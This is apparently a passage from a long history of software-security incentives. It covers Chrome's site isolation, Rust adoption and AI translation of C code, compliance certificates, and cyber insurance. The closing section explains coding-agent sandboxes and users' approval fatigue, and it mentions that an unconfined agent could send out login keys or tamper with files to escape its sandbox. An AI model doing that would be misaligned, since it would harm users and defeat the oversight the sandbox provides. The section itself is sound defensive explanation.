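Chrome's sandbox still did not protect one website's data from another. If someone logged in to their bank's website opened a malicious page, that page could load the bank's website in a frame (a page within the page), and Chrome would run both in the same process. An attacker who took over the process could read the bank's page from memory, or impersonate it and request its cookies from the browser. This threat became more important as people moved more of their personal data from their own disks to websites.

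Site isolation is a browser design that keeps each website's data in its own operating-system process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains how Google built it. Charles Reis also worked on the 2008 design. Chrome assigns each process to one site, such as everything under example.com, and loads frames from other sites in different processes. The main browser process, which succeeded the 2008 kernel, records which site each process belongs to. If a process assigned to a malicious site requests a bank's cookies, the browser blocks the request and can shut the process down.

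Separate processes aren't enough, because a malicious page can request another site's data, such as a bank statement, as if it were a picture. The picture would fail to appear, but the statement would now be in the malicious page's memory. Chrome therefore withholds certain types of file, including web pages, when they come from another site. It can't rely on file labels alone, because many websites label their files wrongly, and filtering by label would have blocked 20% of responses. Chrome also checks the beginning of the file, which brings the figure below 1%, and it lets the file through if it can't confirm the type. Pictures and video from other sites get no protection, because the 2008 rule that websites must work unchanged still limits what Chrome can block.

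The work took five years. About 350 people contributed, adding or changing around 450,000 lines of code. Much of the effort went into features unrelated to security. Searching for a word on a page, for example, had once involved a single process, but now the browser had to collect results from several without revealing to one site what it had found on another.

Google measured how site isolation affected performance by comparing two large groups of Chrome users on Windows in October 2018, one with site isolation and one without. The typical number of processes for web pages rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, or about 75 megabytes for the median user. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing. Some effects were larger. Going back to an earlier page, which is normally almost instant, took 28% longer in the faster cases, although that meant only 50 milliseconds.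 One gaming website, loaded alone in a laboratory test, needed 89% more memory.

### Spectre

Google began building site isolation to contain attackers who exploit flaws in the browser. Then, in January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit the processor. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces that a program can detect by timing later operations. An ordinary program in a web page can use these traces to read data in its own process that the browser's rules should keep from it, even when the browser has no flaw for its maker to patch.

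Browser makers first tried to make the attacks harder by reducing the precision of the clocks available to web pages and switching off a feature for sharing memory, which broke legitimate web applications such as AutoCAD's. But attackers can build a clock in many ways, and can repeat a measurement until even a coarse clock is enough. Browser makers also changed how browsers translate JavaScript into processor instructions, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and could not cover every variant of the attack. With site isolation, a page may still be able to read everything in its own process, but other sites' data is kept in separate processes. This protection depends on the operating system and the processor to keep those processes apart.

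Google had already tested site isolation by using it to separate websites from browser extensions, which affected only about 1% of page loads, and by letting companies turn it on for a few valuable sites of their choice. Companies that did so reported at least 24 problems early on. In mid-2018 Google made it the default for Chrome on desktop and laptop computers. Over the next six months, Google received two reports of bugs that let one site read another's data, down from nine in the previous six months, and site isolation contained both. The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other kinds of bugs once these became less valuable.

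Microsoft had turned on the Windows firewall only after a worm, and Spectre similarly prompted Google to turn on site isolation in Chrome. But Google could respond within months because it had been building site isolation for years. Mozilla officially completed its Electrolysis redesign in May 2018, just before Chrome's change, and had to start a second large redesign to separate sites from one another. Firefox got site isolation in 2021.

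Site isolation was harder to bring to phones because they have less memory. Later in 2019 Google turned on a limited version for Android phones with at least two gigabytes of memory, isolating only sites where users entered a password. This limited the extra memory use to sites where a stolen account was most likely to do harm, but it left people with the cheapest phones without this protection.

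### Why Google paid for it

Few users can tell whether a browser has site isolation. Reis and colleagues deliberately avoided giving websites a way to detect it, and people are more likely to notice the extra memory use than the protection. Google also gives Chrome away, so it could not charge more for the added security.

Chrome's engineers justified site isolation by the severity of the attacks and the weakness of the alternatives. Once it was on, Chrome could also remove the JavaScript changes that slowed programs down and restore the precise clocks and shared memory that web developers wanted. After Spectre, Google was therefore comparing site isolation with less effective defences that had their own drawbacks, and no longer with a faster browser that lacked it.

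Google's business may also explain its investment in browser security, though this is an inference and not something its engineers wrote. Google earns money when people search and see its advertisements, and browsers bring it those people. In 2010 its contract with Mozilla supplied 84% of Mozilla's $123 million in revenue, so Google was paying about $100 million a year for searches from a browser it didn't own. On phones, according to the CMA's *Appendix G Pre installation default settings and choice architecture for mobile browsers*, Google pays manufacturers to pre-install Chrome and shares advertising revenue with them. Paying a few hundred engineers to help keep the web safe is a modest expense compared with what Google spends to bring people to it.

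Google also runs some of the websites that attackers most want to break into. A flaw in Chrome that exposed other sites' data would have exposed Gmail too, so Google would have suffered some of the harm itself. For an independent browser maker, most of the harm would have fallen on other companies and their customers. Google paid the engineers who built site isolation, but the feature also used 9 to 13% more memory on users' computers, probably without their knowing it.

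### Shared code and separate engines

In December 2018, Microsoft announced that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, whose code Google had published for anyone to use. Microsoft made the change mainly so that websites would work better in Edge, and it released the new version in January 2020. The old Edge ran several processes but did not give each site its own. The new one came with site isolation, which neither Microsoft's customers nor a regulator had demanded. Other browsers built on Chromium, such as Opera and Brave, could get the same protection without repeating the five years of work.

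Competition might never have led several browsers to share Chromium's code. If security had been Chrome's main attraction, Google would have had a good reason to keep the code to itself. Most people chose browsers for other reasons, so Google lost little by giving it away. The drawback is that a flaw in Chromium now threatens users of several browsers at once.

Safari used Apple's own engine, WebKit, so Apple had to build site isolation itself. In 2019 Safari still allowed different sites to share a process. In October 2023, researchers demonstrated iLeakage, a Spectre-type attack in which a malicious page opened another site in a new window, got Safari to run both in one process, and read emails and passwords. The attack also worked against Chrome on iPhones, because Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit.

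## Memory-safe languages, 2015 to 2026

Site isolation limits what an attacker can steal after taking over part of a browser. A memory-safe language can prevent many takeovers, because attackers often rely on errors in how a program uses memory.

### How a memory error works

Dan Wallach runs a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to translate old software from C into Rust. His paper *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives a small example in C. A program sets aside eight bytes of memory for a password and keeps a flag that starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the user types the right password. It welcomes the user if the flag is anything but 0. C's copying function doesn't check whether the user's text fits into the eight bytes. If someone types 20 characters, the extra ones spill into the neighbouring memory and can overwrite the flag, so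 the program welcomes a user who typed the wrong password.

Rust keeps track of the length of each piece of text, and ordinary code can't write past the end. If the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) can't confirm in advance that an access is within bounds, it adds a check, and the program stops if the check fails.

Another common error, use-after-free, occurs when a program releases a piece of memory but later uses its address, when something else may be stored there. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case in which the Edge browser took the address of some data belonging to a web page's script, let the script keep running, and then used the address, although the script could have released the data in the meantime. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects ordinary code that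 could use the memory after its owner has released it.

Java, Python and most other languages were already memory-safe, but they usually look for unused memory while the program runs, which is too slow for an operating system's core or networking code. Rust does most of this work before the program runs and is nearly as fast as C.

### The 70% figure

In 2020, Chrome's engineers published an analysis of 912 serious security bugs found since 2015. About 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free errors, according to Chromium's *Memory safety*. A year earlier, Microsoft had reported the same share for the vulnerabilities it fixed and catalogued. Microsoft's figure had barely changed in more than a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. C++ offered bounds-checked array access, but it was not the default, and Microsoft found it difficult to make programmers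 use it.

These figures count the flaws that people found, and attackers might prefer other kinds. But Google (2024) estimated that memory errors made up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a fix.

Memory use gave Chrome's engineers another reason to look for alternatives to sandboxing. Chrome's rules forbid C++ code from handling untrusted data outside a sandbox, so a new feature sometimes needed a new process. On phones, the memory that extra processes need makes the system close other apps and tabs more often, and developers sometimes couldn't ship a feature because its process would use too much. Code in a memory-safe language doesn't need the extra process. By 2025 Chrome had Rust versions of the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON data.

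### Android's record

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reported that the share was down to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it fell below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory errors in Android also fell, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common. ThreatDown gives 223 for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and Google projected 36 for 2024. Together with the shares, these counts imply that Android's total vulnerabilities roughly halved, from about 290 in 2019 to about 150 in 2024.

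Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google could leave it there because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google used an average of 2.5 years, close to what it had seen in Android and Chromium. After five years, e^(−2), or about 14%, of the flaws remain, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Flaws last longer in the open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied in 2022, so the ratio there is 3.4.

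New code is the main source of vulnerabilities, so writing it in a memory-safe language prevents most new ones while the number of old ones declines. In Google's simulation, vulnerabilities fell even as the amount of memory-unsafe code grew.

Rust can explain only part of the decline. Google's own programmers added very little Rust to Android before 2023, and by then the yearly number of memory errors had already fallen by more than half. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably contributed, as did Google's efforts to make its C and C++ safer.

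Vander Stoep estimates a larger improvement for Rust alone, of more than a thousandfold. Engineers had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ had historically contained about 1,000 per million lines. One bug is too few for a precise ratio, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if another 50 were hidden there, the density would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

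The bug was in "unsafe" Rust, which lets programmers do things the compiler can't verify, such as calling C code or controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is written this way. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the bug, so the older defences are still useful.

### Safety and saved work

Google also found that Rust saved its engineers work. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. After acceptance, engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

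Even when changes are matched by size and developer, the Rust and C++ code they modify differs. Most of the Rust is recent, while a C++ change of the same length may affect an old component that many others depend on. The languages also weren't assigned at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for the projects that suited it best. These differences could account for part of the fourfold gap in rollbacks, though a gap of that size is large.

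Google chose memory-safe languages in 2019 because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. The time savings can't have been the reason, since Vander Stoep calls the faster development "the biggest surprise", but they better explain why Google's programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android by 2025. Even engineers who care little about security want their changes accepted quickly and don't want to spend a week undoing them.

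Even Google's concern for security was partly about saving work. A company has to investigate each vulnerability, write a patch and distribute it. Chromium's engineers also found that many ordinary crashes had the same causes as their security bugs. Google does this work itself, whereas much of the harm from an attack falls on outsiders. For example, Heartbleed, a memory error discovered in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL, led to the theft of millions of hospital patients' records.

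Customers had little influence on the choice of language. Phone buyers seldom know which languages the software uses, and they can't see the difference by using the phone. Google's engineers chose Rust and themselves benefited from fewer rollbacks. The change therefore didn't require demand from informed buyers, at least for new code at a company that could afford it.

### What slowed the change

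Converting old code is much less attractive. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) reports that Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and considers rewriting all of it impractical. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. A company can rewrite one part at a time, but the new part must work with the old ones. CPO Magazine names existing libraries and tightly connected code as major obstacles. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to help make Rust and C++ work together.

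Programmers who have built careers on C and C++ may not want to switch to memory-safe languages, and those who do need time to learn them. Vander Stoep suspects that review times for Rust code improved between 2023 and 2024 because Android's developers had become more experienced with the language. Fozi reports that the speed of C and C++ may still justify using them for some defence systems and large AI models.

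Specialised hardware brings other difficulties. Firmware, the software built into a device, often has to run under tight performance limits, and many standard security measures don't work there. Google has used Rust in firmware for years, so these obstacles can be overcome in some cases. Manufacturers of cars and aircraft also need tools that meet their industries' safety standards. Wallach reported that in early 2026 several companies offered Rust tools qualified for cars, but tools qualified for aircraft, trains and spacecraft were still planned.

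Rust has been slow to reach the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system under Android. Google first enabled Rust in Android's 6.12 kernel, which also included its first production Rust driver. Google is now working with Arm and Collabora on a graphics driver. One driver is a small start, but a memory error in a kernel driver may be more serious than one inside Chrome's sandbox because the driver can control the whole machine.

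### The request for roadmaps

In December 2023, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged software makers to publish "memory safe roadmaps". The US National Security Agency (NSA) said each roadmap should include dated phases, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, and plans for training and for code from outside suppliers.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI later added a deadline. In *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), they asked vendors to publish roadmaps for existing products by the end of 2025, except for products whose support would end before 2030. They also called it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative was readily available. The guidance was not binding, but some people in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards making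 vendors legally liable for insecure software, according to Livesay's *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (2025).

Google published a memory-safety strategy in October 2024, but its Android team had started moving to memory-safe languages five years earlier. Microsoft's security team had also recommended Rust in 2019. There appears to be no public count of vendors that met the deadline, so it is hard to tell whether the request persuaded any company that wasn't already making the change.

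A roadmap could still help buyers. They can't inspect millions of lines of code, but they could compare two vendors' plans and ask why one had no dates. But a vendor with nothing good to report could stay silent without a penalty.

### Translating old code with AI

AI may remove much of the work of rewriting. In June 2025 DARPA's TRACTOR programme began funding six teams to automatically translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. Older tools could already produce Rust, but not code that programmers wanted to use. Wallach shows how one of them, c2rust, turned a C program that prints a greeting into dozens of lines of unsafe Rust that would still crash if the user didn't supply a name.

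An Intel team in the programme uses ordinary software to pick one function or data structure at a time and asks a language model to translate it. The compiler rejects any unsafe code, and tests compare the result with the original. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports results on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. With feedback from the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects, and GPT-5.4 did so for 70.

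They also translated a much larger program, 112,000 lines from the libgit2 project, without using its tests. The translation cost roughly $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces. It compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place the translated code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, and the model had left some file operations unfinished. After another $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of human work, the program completed its benchmark script, and the one command they checked in detail gave exactly the right output.

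That is about two cents a line, against the estimate of $1,000. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the Intel team did not finish or fully test the program. Rust's compiler can guarantee that a translation is memory-safe, but not that it does the same job as the original. Old C projects often have poor tests, so checking translations may become the main expense. But Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the C projects at a median cost of $4.20 each, and they guided the translations as well as the experts' tests had.

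In early 2026, Kling (2026) used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, an independent web browser, from C++ to Rust. He required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The 25,000-line port took two weeks instead of several months and caused no new failures in more than 65,000 tests. Ladybird (2026) turned the Rust version on by default. The project had tried to adopt Swift in 2024 and given up.

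Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job with the goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ code by 2030. ITPro's *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’* reports that the advertisement drew a backlash on social media, and that Microsoft's plans turned out not to include rewriting Windows with AI.

Since June 2026, Claude Code has used a Rust version of Bun, the software that runs its JavaScript. AI agents working in parallel wrote that version, using about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to the developers' account in Willison (2026).

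## Security requirements set by large buyers, 2002 to 2026

Individual customers rarely know which language a program is written in or whether its sandbox works, but large organisations employ people to ask such questions before they buy.

At a typical bank or government department, the person who will use a tool picks it, often after a trial. The purchasing department negotiates the price, and a security team sends the seller a questionnaire, asks for certificates or test reports, and checks what data the tool will reach. The team can approve the tool, attach conditions or block it. Its members usually won't use the tool, so inconvenient protections barely affect them, but their colleagues will blame them after a break-in.

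The review also happens before the contract is signed, when the seller can still lose the sale. Jarrett House North's *The market failure of application security*, a 2011 blog post, complained that software buyers ignored security when choosing a product and had no leverage to get flaws fixed after they had paid.

Suppose a software company can build a security control, such as a detailed activity log, for $200,000. Buyers' security teams have been blocking $1 million of contracts because the program lacks one, and the company keeps 40% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. Building the log would bring in $400,000, for a gain of $200,000. If the company sells the same program to individuals for $20 a month at the same margin, each new subscriber contributes $96 a year. The log would have to attract about 2,100 subscribers for a year to cover its cost, and if it attracts none,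 the company loses the whole $200,000.

The same sums give the seller a reason to look for the cheapest proof that will satisfy the security team, so what a large buyer gets depends on what proof it accepts. If a $30,000 certificate would open those contracts without the log, the company would gain $370,000 instead.

### What the certificates check

The main kinds of proof cover quite different things:

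| Proof | Who asks for it | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificate | Governments buying security products | One version of a product, against the security functions its maker claims |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Card companies such as Visa, through banks | How a shop or payment company protects card data |
| SOC 2 report | Businesses buying online services | The seller's internal controls over security and related matters |
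| ISO 27001 certificate | Businesses and public bodies in many countries | The seller's system for managing security risks |
| FedRAMP authorisation | US federal agencies buying cloud services | The service and its operator, against a government list of controls |

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits mainly check a company's procedures. For a SOC 2 report, accountants might sample code changes to confirm that a second programmer approved each one, or check that former employees can no longer log in. Having such a report or an ISO 27001 certificate can determine whether a company wins a large contract, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. But a company can obtain either without anyone trying to break out of its product's sandbox.

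A penetration test examines the product more directly, because hired testers attack it to find its weaknesses. FedRAMP includes one, and so does the payment card standard for many companies, although small shops often only fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

Since July 2002, US policy has required agencies that buy commercial security products for national security systems to choose ones evaluated under standards such as the Common Criteria. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a Common Criteria evaluation, although it concerns a product, concentrates on how the maker developed it, on the assumption that a sound process will probably produce a secure product. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the certificate covers only one configuration. Evaluators certified one version of Windows on the assumption that its users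 were well managed and not hostile, which does not hold on the internet.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that underwent stricter evaluation had fewer flaws. They used software to match the products in 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, and found at least one vulnerability for 362 products. Their main analysis left out smartcards because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database. Among the remaining products, the level of evaluation had almost no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws (−0.28).

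Stricter evaluation may therefore prevent some of the worst flaws, but makers who seek the higher levels may be more careful anyway. The researchers had no comparison group of uncertified products. They also found that evaluators had approved one product when three of its vulnerabilities were already public, and that its maker took three years after certification to fix them.

### The federal attestation form

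In May 2021, after attackers entered several US government departments through an update to SolarWinds' network software, President Biden ordered agencies to demand more secure software. The government's standards institute, NIST, wrote a list of secure development practices. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told them to obtain statements from software makers that they followed some of those practices. The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

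The form was a self-attestation. The seller stated that it followed the practices, and nobody had to inspect its code or attack its product.

The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then, on 23 January 2026, OMB cancelled the requirement. It called the policy "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026) and argued that the policy had put compliance before real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each now sets its own requirements.

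Steve Lipner, who had defended Microsoft's decision to ship Windows XP with its firewall off, now runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argued that the attestation form was not especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet its terms already. His main objection had been that the form covered too few of NIST's practices.

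If Lipner is right about mature companies, the form could have improved software only by changing what less mature companies did, and those companies could have signed it without changing much. OMB had reason to call it unproven, though the standard form had existed for less than two years.

Lipner's better argument is that one statement was valid for the whole government, and agencies didn't need their own experts to write requirements. Suppose the $1 million of contracts in the earlier example comes from ten agencies in equal parts. If all ten ask for the same $200,000 control, it pays for itself. If each asks for a different control at that price, the company would spend $200,000 per agency to earn $40,000, and should refuse them all. Agencies can avoid this by continuing to ask for NIST's practices, as Lipner urged. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*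 (2026), Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for sellers.

### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, publicly put pressure on its suppliers. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), Patrick Opet, its chief information security officer, wrote that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features before security. In the previous three years, the bank had had to cut some suppliers off from its systems after incidents at those companies.

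Opet was particularly worried about services that connect directly to a company's internal data. For example, an AI assistant that organises calendars may hold a digital key to the company's email, and an attacker who breaks into the assistant can use that key. He asked suppliers to turn protections on by default and to provide continuous evidence that they worked, instead of annual compliance checks. He also urged other customers to reject unsafe connections.

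*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter caused a stir at that year's RSA Conference, a large security gathering, and well beyond it. Evidence that suppliers changed their products is harder to find. JPMorganChase updated its own *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) that December, adding requirements for suppliers to inspect traffic leaving their networks, collect security logs centrally and run a formal programme of penetration tests.

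Those changes fit Opet's request for better evidence, but the bank had revised its rules before, so it might have made the changes without his letter. It kept the 2024 section on software development unchanged, even though rushed development was one of his main complaints. It still asks suppliers for an annual risk assessment.

Opet conceded that customers often have little choice but to rely on a few leading providers. Rejecting the company that runs its email would disrupt a bank far more than rejecting a calendar assistant, so security teams have the least power to block purchases from the sellers their companies depend on most.

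### Insurers and multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In 2019 some insurers still tried to encourage it with rewards. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Coalition, an insurance agency for small and medium-sized businesses, offered a lower deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, to customers that already required MFA on their email. After certain email attacks, Coalition would cut the deductible by half, up to a maximum reduction of $10,000.

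As ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became more frequent and more expensive, insurers started to require basic protections before they would sell a policy. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, lists 12 controls that became minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication (MFA). *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes an airport that the insurer Allianz turned away partly because it lacked MFA for remote access.

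An insurer's refusal to cover a company gives it a much stronger reason to spend on security than a discount does. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000 is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. But many customers require their suppliers to carry cyber insurance, so a supplier that can't get it may also lose contracts. Insurers were also reaching more companies. The share of one broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021).

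*Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reported that by 2025, between 90% and 100% of the organisations in Marsh's data used MFA. Insurers' demands only partly explain that figure. Ransomware also gave companies a reason to adopt MFA, and a broker's clients are probably more likely than other companies to have the controls insurers ask for. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested more in their defences to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells such defences, but the result is consistent with insurers' demands.

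Some of that adoption was partial. Scott Stransky, who heads Marsh McLennan's cyber risk research, said in Cybersecurity Dive that many companies use MFA on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA".

### Whether compliant companies suffer fewer breaches

Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the probability of an incident among companies without the control by the probability among companies with it. A ratio above 1 means companies with the control were less likely to have an incident.

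Companies that required MFA for remote logins had fewer incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 1.25). Companies that required it for administrators' accounts, or for the most critical data, had slightly more (ratios of about 0.85). Companies that did all three were 1.4 times less likely to have an incident than companies without these controls. The benefit seems to come from complete coverage, which can't be determined by asking only whether a company "has MFA".

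The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings on a company's machines. But 96% of the companies had it, so they were compared with an unusual 4% that may have neglected much else. Marsh analyzed each control separately, so it couldn't rule this out. Its 2025 study has a similar problem. It found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. But rehearsals mostly help after attackers have got in, so the difference may partly be due to those companies having well-run security teams.

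These studies concern particular controls. It is harder to tell whether a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate makes a breach less likely, because known breaches are rare and companies hide many of them. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) examined whether audits of American listed companies could predict breaches. Its data covered 3,398 companies and more than a decade of reports, but included only 213 breaches at 184 companies. It cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the number reported.

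A company with better security can look worse because it notices more attacks. This might help explain a result that *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) cites, in which security spending reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones.

Insurers' profits provide less direct evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Over eight years, the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios 29% below the market's on average, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain all of this and choosing customers carefully and requiring security controls must also have helped. But an insurer that turns away badly protected companies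 will pay fewer claims even if no company improves its security, so low loss ratios don't establish that its customers became safer.

Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers improve security much, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay. Dingchen Ning, whose study Pain and Romanosky summarise, found that insurers chose customers largely based on the customers' own questionnaire answers, even though outside security scores may predict claims better. But Ning found no sign that companies became more careless after buying insurance.

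### Paid assessors, checklists and small suppliers

The seller usually chooses and pays its own assessor. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a start-up that used AI to speed up compliance, of inventing evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to firms that approved them without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve called the accusations misleading. *Too Sassy for Compliance 2*, by jcmunera, reports Delve's reply that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and that its templates are ordinary starting points.

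If the accusations are true, a careless company could buy the same report as a careful one for the same price, and the report would not help buyers in a lemons market tell them apart. Buyers could avoid the conflict of interest by paying for their own inspections, but a supplier with 200 customers might then face 200 inspections, most of them checking the same things. A shared report is much cheaper, and the risk of losing their licences and reputations should deter auditors from fraud if customers read the reports. However, Corporate Compliance Insights describes buyers who relax and move on as soon as they have one. Buyers may have reason to be more careful in future, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could themselves face legal claims.

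Critics also complain that checklists replace judgement, as when companies add MFA only where it satisfies a checklist item. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) argues that standards such as ISO 27001 are too broad to work well against cyberattacks. It cites the number of publicised breaches, but that number can't show whether certified companies had fewer.

The strongest argument for checklists is that many attacks exploit basic omissions. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate by the Identity Theft Resource Center that simple protections such as MFA could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. A checklist can catch a missing protection even if the buyer has no security experts. It becomes less useful for comparing suppliers once nearly all of them have the protections it lists. Marsh now finds that the type of MFA a company uses matters more than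 whether it has MFA at all.

Expensive certificates hurt small suppliers most. A company with a 40% margin would earn $120,000 from $300,000 of contracts that required a certificate. If the certificate cost $200,000, the company would do better to give up the contracts, even if its product were safer than a larger rival's.

Small Danish software companies interviewed for *No Silver Bullet* (2025) said that customers who asked for a certificate would sometimes negotiate or accept other evidence. One company had passed a check against ISO 27001 without getting certified, and several showed customers the results of penetration tests. A good penetration test may reveal more about the product than a certificate of the company's procedures would, but some suppliers used automated tools that instantly produce a report with a colour-coded score. Delve had also promised speed, saying it could cut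 compliance work from weeks or months to days. In January 2026, two months before the accusations, one of its founders told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers.

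## Sandboxes for coding agents, 2025 and 2026

A coding agent's own controls, rather than its maker's certificates, determine what it can do on a programmer's machine. The earliest such control was the approval prompt. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk.

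### Approval fatigue

Users tired of the prompts within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they were approving 97% of them by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of that gap must come from taste, since a developer can dislike a harmless plan.

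Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, which told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

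The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real passwords on the machine. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The artificial setting also doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the prompts accumulated.

Many users had stopped seeing most of the approval prompts anyway. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write the program itself. About 62% of users had turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the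 prompts off.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access to the machine.

### How an agent sandbox works

Suppose the agent from the first section has changed the code that handles dates and wants to run the project's tests. With a sandbox like Claude Code's, this happens:

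1. The tool starts the test command with reduced permissions. Every program that the command starts has the same restrictions.
2. The command can write to the project's folder. If it tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system refuses.
3. If a test tries to contact a server, it can't connect directly. Its only way out is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on if the address is on an approved list.
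4. If the address isn't on the list, the proxy asks the user. The user also gets a prompt if the command needs anything else outside the boundary.

In Anthropic's view, a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. An agent with an open network connection could send out the keys that log the user in to other computers. If the agent could change any file, it could tamper with the machine to escape the sandbox and then use the network.

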